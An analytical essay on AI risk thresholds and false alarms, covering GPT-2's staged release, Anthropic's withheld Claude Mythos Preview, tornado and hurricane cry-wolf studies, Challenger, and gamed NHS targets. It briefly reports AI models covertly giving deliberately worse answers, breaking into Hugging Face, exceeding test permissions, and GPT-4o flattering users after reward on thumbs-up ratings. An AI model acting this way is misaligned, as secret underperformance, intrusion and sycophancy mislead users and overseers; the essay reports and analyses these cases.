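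His cost figures are a stronger argument against relying on secrecy. He quotes an estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and calculates that the same training would cost about $250 in 2024, a 200-fold fall in five years. That is about 2.9-fold a year, close to the slower rate in the earlier example about compute thresholds. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training such a model at about $20, which would be a 2,500-fold fall from $50,000, or 4.8-fold a year. At either rate, withholding a model can only delay others from training a similar one, and many companies and universities could already afford GPT-2's original price.

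Clark concluded that policy should favour a few measures that would be useful in any future over rules built around one confident picture of the risk. He had become wary of licences for AI developers and of new regulators, partly because he thinks governments rarely give up powers. He still supported a proposal from the 2019 post that governments should systematically monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

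Clark was fairly candid about his own work, and his admissions about timing and evidence deserve weight. His policy conclusions deserve a little less, because by 2024 he was helping to run a company that licensing would have affected. They also don't follow from GPT-2 alone. A forecast that came true years late is a reason to prepare measures that can wait until they are needed, but it doesn't show that later models will be as harmless as GPT-2. Clark accepted that strong regulation might be necessary if AI kept improving as he expected.

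### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic, which Clark still helped lead, withheld a model in much the same way. It gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, to help them defend their software. The Decoder lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits.

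None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's July 2026 policy concerns hacking, so Anthropic too seems to have made a judgement about one model rather than applied a fixed threshold. But the evidence was much better than in 2019. Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and it described several of them. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely tested video and audio library. An automated testing tool had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw.

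The model could also turn flaws into working attacks. In a test using vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview did this 181 times, while Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had done it twice in several hundred attempts. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of how the program ran in ten fully patched targets, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

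| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Danger named | Fake news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam | Finding and exploiting flaws in software |
| Evidence at the announcement | Sample texts and scores on language tests | Particular flaws, and counts of working attacks |
| Stated use of the delay | Discussion, later also research on misuse and detection | Repairing software before similar models spread |
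| Wider release | Full model public after nine months | A successor with safeguards after two months |

These results came from Anthropic, but outsiders can check some of them. OpenBSD's maintainers can look for the flaw in their own code, and the public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists a 17-year-old flaw that the model found in FreeBSD, another operating system. The claim about thousands of flaws is much harder to check because most of them are still secret. Even so, Anthropic came closer than OpenAI had to Clark's own standard that strong claims need strong evidence. The model also worked without human help, so a person misusing it would need less skill, which was the part of the threat that OpenAI had misjudged.

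The Decoder also cites people outside Anthropic who had noticed a change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, recalled that AI-written security reports used to be obviously wrong and rather funny, until about a month earlier, when "the world switched". Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. They confirm that AI systems in general had become good at finding flaws, though neither was describing a test of Mythos Preview. This makes Anthropic's claims easier to believe, but it also makes withholding the model look less effective, because attackers had some of the same help if models already on sale were producing those reports. The programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding vulnerabilities.

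Substitute models weaken the case for withholding in 2026, as they did in 2019, but Anthropic's delay was more useful than OpenAI's. OpenAI's delay led to a public discussion and a detector that wasn't accurate enough to use alone. Anthropic's delay gave its partners time to fix flaws, which stay fixed when another developer builds an equally capable model. A delay of a few months can therefore do lasting good if partners find and fix the flaws quickly enough.

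### The release in June, and "scare, hype, release"

Two months later Anthropic released two new models. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, describes them as identical apart from their safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 went to selected partners. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers that screened for requests about subjects such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and either blocked them or passed them to a less capable model.

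The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, took this as proof that the alarm had been for show. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had all put their names to the GPT-2 post before they moved to Anthropic. He accused them of repeating one routine for seven years: "Scare, hype, release." He wrote that the world hadn't ended, Anthropic's valuation had jumped, and the supposedly dangerous model was now on sale to anyone.

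He is right about the names and the incentive. A company gains attention by calling its own product dangerously powerful, so its word alone should count for less. But the company has that incentive whether or not the claim is true, and the incentive has no bearing on whether OpenBSD had a flaw.

His other evidence is weaker. Anthropic hadn't predicted that the world would end by June. It had also restricted the model to chosen partners for those two months, so the absence of disasters is weak evidence of what an open release would have done. The June release broadly followed the plan Anthropic had set out in April, which was to develop safeguards first and then make models of this class widely available. If the classifiers worked, the product on general sale also lacked the abilities that had caused the concern. Anthropic admits that the classifiers are imperfect, so Marcus could fairly have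 asked how easily people could get round them. An independent evaluation of the unrestricted model would be a better test of his charge, but according to DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, none was available for Mythos 5 when the newsletter went to press.

A company can damage its standing by concealing a precaution as well as by announcing one. Anthropic lost some trust this way in June, in a case unrelated to GPT-2. At first, Fable 5 gave deliberately worse answers to requests about building advanced AI without telling users. Developers were furious, and the policy analyst Dean Ball called the secrecy "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon changed the system so that users would know when it had refused a request or passed it on.

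### Did GPT-2 cost later warnings an audience?

The events of 2026 don't look much like a cry-wolf effect. Dozens of organisations joined Anthropic's programme. Marcus, who complained that people had believed Anthropic too readily, describes alarmed newspaper coverage and private meetings in Washington.

Disbelief began before the uneventful release. Within a day of the GPT-2 announcement, when nobody could yet know whether harm would follow, Howard had heard people accuse OpenAI of seeking publicity. Sceptics in 2019 objected that OpenAI had broken with the field's habit of sharing its work and that its evidence was thin. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, liked the gradual process, and his own institute had adopted a staged release, but he doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted". Critics could have made the same complaints if someone had later used GPT-2 to cause a scandal.

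People clearly used GPT-2 as a comparison, but for opposite purposes. Marcus used it to dismiss Anthropic's warning. The Decoder used it to argue that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had real evidence. Willison, who had recommended Clark's reassessment to his readers in 2024, remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he expected that this time the caution was justified. He allowed for one earlier false alarm and still took the new warning seriously, which is roughly how a sensible listener should respond.

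This evidence could miss people who stopped listening after 2019, because Marcus and Willison write about AI for a living and such people wouldn't necessarily announce it. Experiments that compare people who have and haven't received false alarms are a better way to look for this effect. The GPT-2 episode may also have made withholding a model look futile or embarrassing. The Decoder recounts that the industry largely dropped staged release and chose to ship models with safeguards instead, though commercial pressure could easily explain that as well. The best-documented change of mind is Clark's. He helped give the warning, and the experience left him more doubtful about acting on confident predictions of risk.

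The comparison with GPT-2 does seem to have raised the standard of proof, because a company that withholds a model now has to explain how its case is different. Anthropic could point to flaws in particular programs. A company warning about a biological threshold mostly can't offer similar evidence, because publishing a working demonstration would be dangerous and the careful experiments so far have been inconclusive. If the memory of GPT-2 does cause people to ignore a sound warning, that warning is more likely to be about a biological threshold.

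## How people react when a threshold is crossed and nothing happens

The effect of false alarms is easier to study in weather than in AI. About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so researchers can compare people who have had many of them with people who have had few. For AI, they can't observe whether people would have taken later warnings more seriously without the GPT-2 episode in 2019.

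Most of this research is about whether the public stops heeding warnings. After a threshold is crossed and nothing happens, the people in charge of a dangerous system could also become careless, or anyone who sees the next danger could learn to keep quiet about it. These three problems need different remedies, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

### Tornado warnings

Tornado casualties provide evidence for a cry-wolf effect. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied tornadoes that struck the United States between 1986 and 2004. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where the false-alarm ratio (the share of warnings that no tornado followed) was higher, even after adjusting for factors such as the tornado's strength. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated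 with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by phone about what they had done, within a month of one of 17 tornadoes or warnings between 2008 and 2010. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. The estimates imply that a false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher goes with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

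The people who responded less didn't seem to know that they had had more false alarms. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2, although the official ratio was above 50% in most areas. The official ratio predicted what people did, but their own ratings didn't. This differs from the fable, in which the villagers stay at home because they remember the boy's earlier shouts.

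Habit could explain this, since people who have often heard a siren when nothing happened may react less, even if they never count the false alarms. But the counties may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. Everyone interviewed about the same event shared one county's ratio, so the result is based on at most 17 different values, not 804. The response rate was only 11%, and 31% of respondents were over 65. Trainor and colleagues advise caution about the finding.

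A larger survey found no such effect. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States online in 2016. The official false-alarm ratio in their counties averaged about 88%, but their guesses averaged 39%. As in the earlier study, people's guesses bore little relation to the official figures. This time, the official ratio also didn't predict whether people said they had acted on a tornado alert.

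People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. This may be because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take shelter more often, so the correlation does not show that false alarms make people careful.

Lim and colleagues also asked people how they feel when a warning turns out to be a false alarm. Respondents reported much more relief and gratitude, less fear, and about the same amount of anger as during the warning. 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 44% said they would be more critical of it. These are predictions about their own behaviour and deserve less weight than what people did after a real warning.

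Differences in method could explain why the two surveys disagree. Trainor and colleagues asked about a tornado or warning in the past month, which people should remember fairly well. Lim and colleagues relied on older memories, in a region where the ratio was high nearly everywhere, so they were less likely to detect a difference. A modest effect seems likely, though perhaps smaller than the death tolls suggest. Any such effect doesn't seem to depend on people consciously deciding that the forecaster can't be trusted.

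Trainor and colleagues also asked respondents what a false alarm is. About 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, 35% described a warning given without good cause, and a few accused forecasters of lying. The two main answers are close to the distinction between a false alarm and a mistaken warning. If a company calls its warning a false alarm after a quiet year, a third of its audience may think it is admitting that it had no good reason to warn.

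### Two hurricanes that missed

Two hurricanes in 1996 let researchers compare how the same people responded to successive warnings. The governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for Hurricane Bertha and then for Hurricane Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Less than two weeks after Fran, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's team approached people outside shops and interviewed 271 residents of two South Carolina resorts. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reports that 42% of them had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran.

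More people left after a false alarm than before it, but Fran was the stronger storm, so the false alarm may still have kept some people at home. The reasons people gave are better evidence. Among the 21% who said they wouldn't leave for another hurricane, only a few mentioned earlier storms that had missed. Most thought their homes were safe, and 81% of them hadn't left for either Bertha or Fran. Dow concluded that earlier false alarms had played only a minor role.

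Dow was more worried about the officials, who she thought had lost a good deal of credibility. The governor's order helped convince people to leave, but when asked for the most reliable source of information, 15–18% named the Weather Channel and only 6–8% named the governor's office. The interviews can't show that false alarms caused the loss of credibility, because people may simply have had better television forecasts than before.

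Still, the case shows how someone who issues warnings can lose credibility without the public becoming less safe. People in South Carolina could check the governor's advice against a source they trusted more. Someone who doubts an AI company's warning needs a similar source, such as an independent evaluator with access to the model.

### Fewer false alarms, or better information?

In a laboratory, researchers can control how many false alarms people get. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had 354 psychology students play the manager of a road maintenance company and decide each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000, so by the cost-loss rule they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

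In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, a computer aid advised some students on when to salt roads, and the researchers varied how readily it recommended salting. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that at the normal setting, 29 of the aid's 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms (64%). At a more cautious setting, 38 of 56 were (68%), so the eleven extra recommendations caught only two more freezes. Students who got the more cautious advice followed it less often, trusted it less and made worse financial decisions. LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate and knew of no earlier controlled experiment showing a significant cry-wolf effect in decisions about the weather.

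But according to Lim and colleagues' summary of the experiment, a lower false-alarm ratio didn't significantly improve compliance. Telling the students the probability of freezing improved both their compliance and their decisions more than lowering the ratio did.

*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), a doctoral thesis, describes earlier experiments that help to explain why. Students who got advice without a probability followed it for about three nights on average before giving up on it. Nearly 60% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms, although following them was still the right policy in the long run. Explaining the arithmetic behind the advice made no difference. Students who got the advice together with the chance of freezing made better decisions than those who got only a temperature.

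LeClerc suggests that people reject advice given without a probability because it seems to come from someone with a different attitude to risk. If they are given a probability, they can apply their own attitude to risk. This fits the case of the shepherd, who could only shout "wolf" to neighbours who had less to lose than he did.

He also found that trust didn't recover when the forecasts were poor at first and improved later. If the same is true of AI, the early thresholds are the riskiest for a warner's reputation, because people set them when they know least about the danger.

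These experiments used students playing for small prizes. Forecasters can check a 20% chance of frost against many earlier nights with the same forecast, but nobody has a similar record for an AI threshold. A probability might still help people understand what someone means by a warning about AI, though they have less reason to trust the number than they do with a frost forecast.

American forecasters have tried the other approach. In 2017 The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that their skill hadn't changed but they had raised their warning threshold. They gave fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes and left people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit, but his earlier work gives the change only limited support. In 2009 he and Sutter estimated that false alarms and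 warning time affected casualties about equally, and concluded that the weather service couldn't save lives by accepting more of one kind of error to reduce the other.

Ripberger and colleagues found in 2015 that missed storms also damage trust. Someone who raises the warning threshold to protect their credibility may instead lose it by missing storms, which does more harm.

### Near misses

The people who run a dangerous system also see that nothing happened, and they often decide which precautions to keep. Their experience can mislead them most after a near miss.

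Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, proposed that managers learn little from near misses because they count them as successes. They had students and NASA staff rate a manager whose space mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. The lucky manager got about the same ratings as the successful one. The raters showed outcome bias by crediting a manager for a bad decision that happened to turn out well.

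Further experiments tested whether near misses change what people do next. Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data on failures and gave some of them an extra paragraph about near misses. Those who read it were more willing to choose the riskier option. The same risk felt smaller to them, though they hadn't necessarily concluded that a failure was less likely.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. In scenarios such as an approaching hurricane or a storm threatening an oil rig, people who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that hadn't occurred took bigger risks afterwards, but people became more cautious when the description made clear that a disaster had almost occurred. The event can be the same in both cases, so whoever writes the incident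 report has a good deal of influence over what people learn from it.

This may also help explain the mixed results on hurricanes. Dillon's *Close encounters* points out that a narrow escape can make people either more or less likely to evacuate next time. A storm that turns away and one that tears the roof off the house next door are both near misses, but they leave different impressions.

### Challenger

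*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is the best-known account of carelessness building up over years. It is about the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design didn't allow for any damage to the seals. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them. They investigated, decided there was still a margin of safety, and went on flying. Later flights came back with more damage, and the engineers judged it partly by what earlier flights had survived. On a cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and the seven people aboard Challenger died.

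Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. In her account, the engineers mostly followed their own procedures and weren't reckless. They began with something close to a fixed threshold, no erosion at all, and replaced it with a judgement about how much erosion was tolerable. Each safe flight then made the new standard look better supported. Their baseline shifted just as it did for the Twitter users who stopped remarking on unusual weather, even though the engineers were experts examining the evidence closely.

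A hypothetical example shows why the safe flights should have worried the engineers. Suppose a sound joint damages its seal on 1% of flights and never causes a disaster. A faulty joint damages its seal on 30% of flights, and a tenth of those, or 3% of all flights, end in disaster. The engineers initially think there is a 10% chance the joint is faulty.

| What they record after one safe flight | Factor by which the odds of a fault change | New chance of a fault |
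|---|---|---|
| Only that the crew came home | 0.97 / 1 = 0.97 | 9.7% |
| The seal was undamaged | 0.70 / 0.99 = 0.71 | 7.3% |
| The seal was damaged | 0.27 / 0.01 = 27 | 75% |

A safe landing can be weak evidence that the joint is sound or strong evidence that it is faulty. Someone who records only whether each flight landed safely will slowly grow more confident in the joint until the disaster.

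Challenger is a single case, and people studied it because it ended badly. Engineers probably often judge an unexpected flaw tolerable and turn out to be right, but those decisions are rarely studied. Vaughan's account shows how repeated success can lead people to relax a threshold, but not how often this happens or how often it is a mistake.

AI companies are in a similar position after a release. They learn very little from recording only that no catastrophe followed. They would learn more from tracking how many dangerous requests got past a filter, or how often a model went beyond what it was allowed to do during a test. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules after its models broke into Hugging Face, which is how people tend to react when they think a disaster nearly happened. But that incident was public and embarrassing. The experiments suggest that a company is more likely to draw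 the wrong lesson from an incident that outsiders never hear about and that it can count as a success.

### Do people who see a danger keep quiet?

Economou and colleagues described a hypothetical forecaster who is too afraid of embarrassment to issue the highest warning. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) looked for the same fear in real people, in ten studies with 5,342 participants.

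In the first study, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risk who believed there was a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. The virus would kill millions, but they could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. If the virus killed two million people, the vaccine would save an average of 100,000 lives (5% of two million) at $100,000 each, so the warning was easy to justify. Even so, people who would have to give their names were less willing to warn than people who could stay anonymous.

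Later studies compared unlikely disasters with likely but smaller ones. One storm, for example, had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and another had a 99% chance of killing one million. The expected number of deaths is about the same for both.

| Participants | What they rated | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| 397 Americans, 5% virus | Likelihood of warning (1 to 7) | 4.56 if named, 5.25 if anonymous |
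| The same people | Concern about blame for warning | 4.12 if named, 2.90 if anonymous |
| 539 Americans, storm | Willingness to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously | 3.67 for the unlikely storm, 3.24 for the likely one |
| 500 AI researchers | Worry about criticism for warning | 3.56 for an unlikely, severe AI risk, 2.96 for a likely, smaller one |

The AI researchers had all published at leading machine learning conferences. Caviola and colleagues found a similar pattern among 498 elected local politicians in the United States. The politicians were keener to write anonymously about an unlikely but large loss of revenue than about a likely but smaller one.

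The fear of blame is realistic. People thought the same decision to warn was less justifiable if the danger hadn't materialised. Caviola and colleagues found this outcome bias in judges and lawyers too.

This evidence shows more clearly that people are reluctant to warn than that they stay silent. Even the people who had to give their names scored a little above the midpoint of the scale for willingness to warn. They were imagining a decision, and the AI researchers rated how much they would worry about criticism, not whether they would stay quiet. Warning of a catastrophic risk may also attract criticism because the risk sounds outlandish, however likely it is. But people who decide not to warn usually leave no record, so imagined cases may be the best evidence available for now.

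People were more willing to warn when there was objective evidence of the danger and when others had already spoken up. Saying that the danger was unlikely but worth addressing also helped. If the danger then didn't appear, people trusted the warner more and blamed them less than one who hadn't mentioned the odds. Stating a probability therefore seems to protect the warner as well as help the audience, as it did in the road-salting experiments.

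Caviola and colleagues also propose systems that let experts warn anonymously, which could suit an employee who is worried about a model. The public would find these warnings harder to use because they couldn't check the person's record or motives. The systems would partly address this by publishing evidence, arguments and some information about the person's expertise. A company can't warn anonymously about its own model, though.

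People who issue warnings may also hold back because they believe in the cry-wolf effect. *'Deaf Ears'* (Mackie, 2016) describes emergency agencies that may delay a flood or bushfire warning, or play down its severity, because they worry that the public will tire of warnings. If the effect on the public is modest, as the tornado and hurricane studies suggest, fear of it could do more damage than the effect itself. Grace had a similar worry about people who think they have only one chance to raise the alarm about AI.

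### Has anyone cried wolf about AI?

In 2023 many prominent AI scientists and executives signed a statement about the risk of human extinction from AI, and governments began to take the subject seriously. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, worried that this success had come too soon. He thought AI capable of such harm was probably more than ten years away. If so, people in 2028 would find the alarm of 2023 silly, just as the real danger was approaching and leaders' support mattered most.

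He didn't think the warnings were wrong, but he wanted people to say openly that they didn't know when the danger would arrive and that it might take decades. He also advised them to stay on good terms with researchers who study present harms such as bias, because they were likely to look right in five years.

Several readers doubted that anyone would feel foolish in 2028. They expected AI to keep getting more impressive and more involved in people's lives, so worry would seem more reasonable each year, even without a catastrophe. One pointed to a chatbot that had apparently contributed to a suicide as the kind of event that would keep people worried. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this was a strong reply. Another reader disagreed, arguing that if AI is impressive and useful and hasn't caused a disaster, people will conclude that it is safe and that the pessimists slowed down something good.

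By late 2026 the first group looks closer to the truth. OpenAI itself was proposing limits on superintelligence in November, which is hard to reconcile with general embarrassment about the warnings of 2023. This isn't a clean test of the cry-wolf effect, however, because in the intervening years models became much more capable and broke into a real company's systems. Ó hÉigeartaigh was describing a world with slower progress and milder harms, and nobody knows how people would have reacted there.

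Others think the damage has already happened. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, said in December 2024 that people were starting to discount predictions from AI safety advocates, because new systems kept coming out and the world had not ended. A writer who sympathised with those advocates asked on Twitter for specific forecasts of catastrophe that had proved false, and got none that met her standard. The well-known open letters and statements of 2023 gave no dates for a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had said that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043.

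She found thresholds instead. In 2023 a non-profit called The Future Society had proposed strict requirements for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP, which it classed as a potential existential risk if seriously misaligned. At least one model above 10^23 FLOP was already free to download. A protest group called StopAI had reportedly demanded the deletion of every model above that threshold. She insisted that asking for a rule is different from predicting a disaster without it, but she accepted that such low thresholds contribute to a crying-wolf effect.

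She is right about the difference, which matters for judging the people who set a threshold but may matter less to the public. A threshold usually comes without a probability, so a reader can easily take "regulate models above this line" to mean "models above this line will kill us", and then notice that this hasn't happened.

Her search was also limited, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of her followers already agreed with her. A longer search might find more bad predictions, but even a complete list wouldn't answer Roose. In both tornado surveys, the number of false alarms people thought they had experienced bore little relation to the actual number. Advocates could likewise have a reputation for crying wolf without having made bad predictions. Roose offered only an observation, and nobody has shown how widespread that reputation is.

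### From tornadoes to AI

The weather research applies to AI better where it concerns single warnings and their wording than where it depends on repetition. The counties in Lim and colleagues' surveys had an average of about 13 tornado warnings in five years, and the students LeClerc studied made dozens of decisions in one sitting. Serious warnings about AI have been much rarer, so most people have had little chance to get used to ignoring them. They may rely on one memorable case instead, as some commentators do with GPT-2.

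A tornado warning also ends within an hour or so, when people know they are safe and many feel relieved. After a model crosses a threshold, it usually stays in use and the danger stays uncertain, so the warning is never clearly shown to be wrong and the public can never relax. People may be less angry about this than about a clear false alarm, but they may also just get used to the warning.

Tornadoes strike every year, which reminds people why the warnings exist, but nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. A forecaster with a poor record can regain some credibility when a storm hits, but someone warning of human extinction can't, because nobody would survive to see that the warning was right.

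Financial interests also make the AI case harder. An AI company that warns about its own product may look as if it is advertising, and companies that want to avoid regulation have a reason to bring up every warning that came to nothing. Tornado warnings don't have this problem, because forecasters don't sell what they warn about and no industry profits from telling people that tornadoes are harmless. A government that halts a model may also give up far more than a household that shelters from a tornado for half an hour, so even a small loss of trust could change the government's decision.

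The near-miss experiments seem closer to conditions inside an AI company, where engineers and managers run a complicated system under deadlines. But those experiments used storms and space missions, and none of the published experiments described above tested how people respond to an AI incident.

Researchers could collect the missing evidence on listeners fairly easily, with an experiment that none of the studies above includes. They could randomly assign legislators or voters to read about either an earlier AI warning that came to nothing or something else. They could then warn both groups of a new danger, giving half of each group a probability, and ask whether they would support a costly precaution against it.

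Carelessness inside companies is harder for outsiders to study. Signs of it would appear in company records, which might show less time spent testing each new model after several uneventful releases, or a filter loosened without new evidence that it was unnecessary. Testing could also get faster because the tools improved, so an investigator would have to ask staff why it had changed. The investigator could also ask whether anyone had chosen not to raise a concern because an earlier one had come to nothing.

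## Watching for harms that no threshold names

A company could take all its thresholds seriously, even after many uneventful crossings, and still miss a harm that none of them covers. Critics who say that thresholds crowd out other concerns are claiming that people would have paid more attention to the unlisted harm if the list hadn't existed. A missed harm isn't enough to show this, because nobody can list everything. It is usually easy to find out whether a threshold covered a harm, but much harder to find out whether the list caused people to neglect it.

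### Splitting effort between two tasks

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this problem in 1991. In its simplest form, an employee divides limited effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only one. If the employer rewards the measured results, the employee shifts effort from the unmeasured task to the measured one, even if the employer cares about both. Teachers whose pay depends on exam results, for example, have a reason to spend less time on anything the exam leaves out.

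Suppose a safety team has 100 hours a week, and spends $t$ of them on listed risks and the rest on unlisted ones. The protection it gets from either kind of work is the square root of the hours, so the first few hours help most. The team cares equally about both kinds, but its managers add a reward $b$ for results on the listed risks, such as praise or promotion. The team then chooses $t$ to maximise

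$$(1+b)\sqrt{t}+\sqrt{100-t}$$

and the best split satisfies

$$\frac{t}{100-t}=(1+b)^2$$

With no extra reward, the team spends 50 hours on listed risks and 50 on unlisted ones. If $b$ is 1, so that listed work counts double, it spends 80 hours on listed risks and 20 on unlisted ones. Protection against listed risks rises by 26%, so a manager who looks only at the measured results sees an improvement. But protection against unlisted risks falls by 37%, and total protection falls by 5%.

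In the same example, the criticism fails if work on the listed risks really does twice as much good, because 80 and 20 is then the right split. Having a list can also persuade the company to give the team more time. With 11% more, total protection is back where it started, although the unlisted risks still get only about 22 hours. Showing that a company spends a small share of its effort on unlisted risks is therefore not enough to support the criticism.

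Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer should reward the measured task less strongly when an important unmeasured task competes with it, and may do better by giving the two tasks to different people. In the example, a second team with its own 50 hours would keep working on unlisted risks no matter how strongly the managers rewarded the first team.

### Health-service targets in England

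The English health service is a well-documented real case. From 2001 the government published yearly star ratings for hospitals, ambulance services and other health organisations, based on a few key targets and a wider set of indicators. Managers whose organisations did badly were more likely to lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006) studied what followed in *What's measured is what matters*.

One key target was for ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The target had existed since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some services managed only 40%. It began to count towards the star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70%. The target had not changed, so the improvement seems to have come from the consequences attached to it.

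Some of the recorded improvement was not real. If a service records its times honestly, the number of calls should fall gradually as response times increase. In some services it jumped at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had recorded times between eight and nine minutes as within eight. A government inspectorate found "corrected" times in a third of ambulance services. Services also disagreed about which emergency calls were life-threatening, and the share they classed that way ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Some allegedly moved depots from the countryside to towns, which would raise the percentage of calls reached in time but make rural patients wait longer.

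The target also stopped measuring the wait too early. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, the clock stopped when the first vehicle arrived, even if it was a motorbike and the patient needed to go to hospital. One in four patients who needed hospital treatment then had a further wait that the target didn't record.

Most of this is manipulation of the measured task rather than neglect of the unmeasured one. The clearest example of neglect comes from a large hospital's eye clinic. The hospital met its waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to its incident records, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, which is probably an undercount. Investigators could trace the harm to the target because they knew which appointments the hospital had cancelled or delayed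 to meet it.

Hospitals also had a target for seeing emergency patients within four hours. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting it. Those ambulances couldn't answer other calls, so hospitals that met the target this way made the ambulance service's job harder.

The targets may still have been worth having. At the end of March 2003, almost nobody in England had reportedly waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which didn't use star ratings, the figures were 10%, 16% and 22% of those on the waiting list. Bevan and Hood couldn't tell how much of the English improvement was real. *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (Bevan, 2009) concludes that they had not and argues that patients had received better care. A summary of his research by LSE, his university, concludes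 that targets with penalties can work if they measure something important accurately and are hard to manipulate. It gives ambulance response times as an example, although the inspectors' findings cast doubt on that choice.

Bevan and Hood also describe the deaths of many children after heart surgery at a Bristol hospital in the 1990s, which wouldn't have lowered the hospital's star rating. But the deaths happened before star ratings existed, so the ratings can't have caused anyone to overlook them. Examples of harms outside an AI company's thresholds also need to be checked for whether the thresholds were in place at the time.

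### Security work at Anthropic

Karnofsky gives an example from inside Anthropic that is close to the two-task model. Under the old RSP, models that needed ASL-3 protections also needed stronger security, and the company concentrated on preventing theft of model weights. It put a lot of effort into a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that Anthropic did too little ordinary security work as a result, such as making many small improvements that protect against many kinds of attack but don't look impressive individually.

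The policy named one kind of security and covered the other in much less detail, so Anthropic had a reason to favour the first. Staff also disagreed about what the first required. Some thought that even a technically skilled employee with permission to use the weights should be unable to steal them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met even without the limits on data that it had worked hard on.

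He is well placed to know, but he is expressing a worry and gives no figures for the hours or money spent on each kind of security. He also says that the policy led Anthropic to build up its security capacity, so ordinary security may have had a smaller share of a larger total. He admits that he used to emphasize protecting weights more than he would now. If others at Anthropic shared his earlier view, it would have shaped both the list and the budget, so they might have spent the money the same way without any policy.

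He has a similar doubt about the filters against misuse. Anthropic made its models very hard to trick on a few listed subjects, and he isn't sure this was better than making them somewhat harder to trick on many. The 2026 rewrite of the RSP was partly an attempt to choose such goals more carefully.

### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April the company knew that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

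OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had started rewarding the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. It had also made other changes that each looked helpful on their own. OpenAI believes that all these changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

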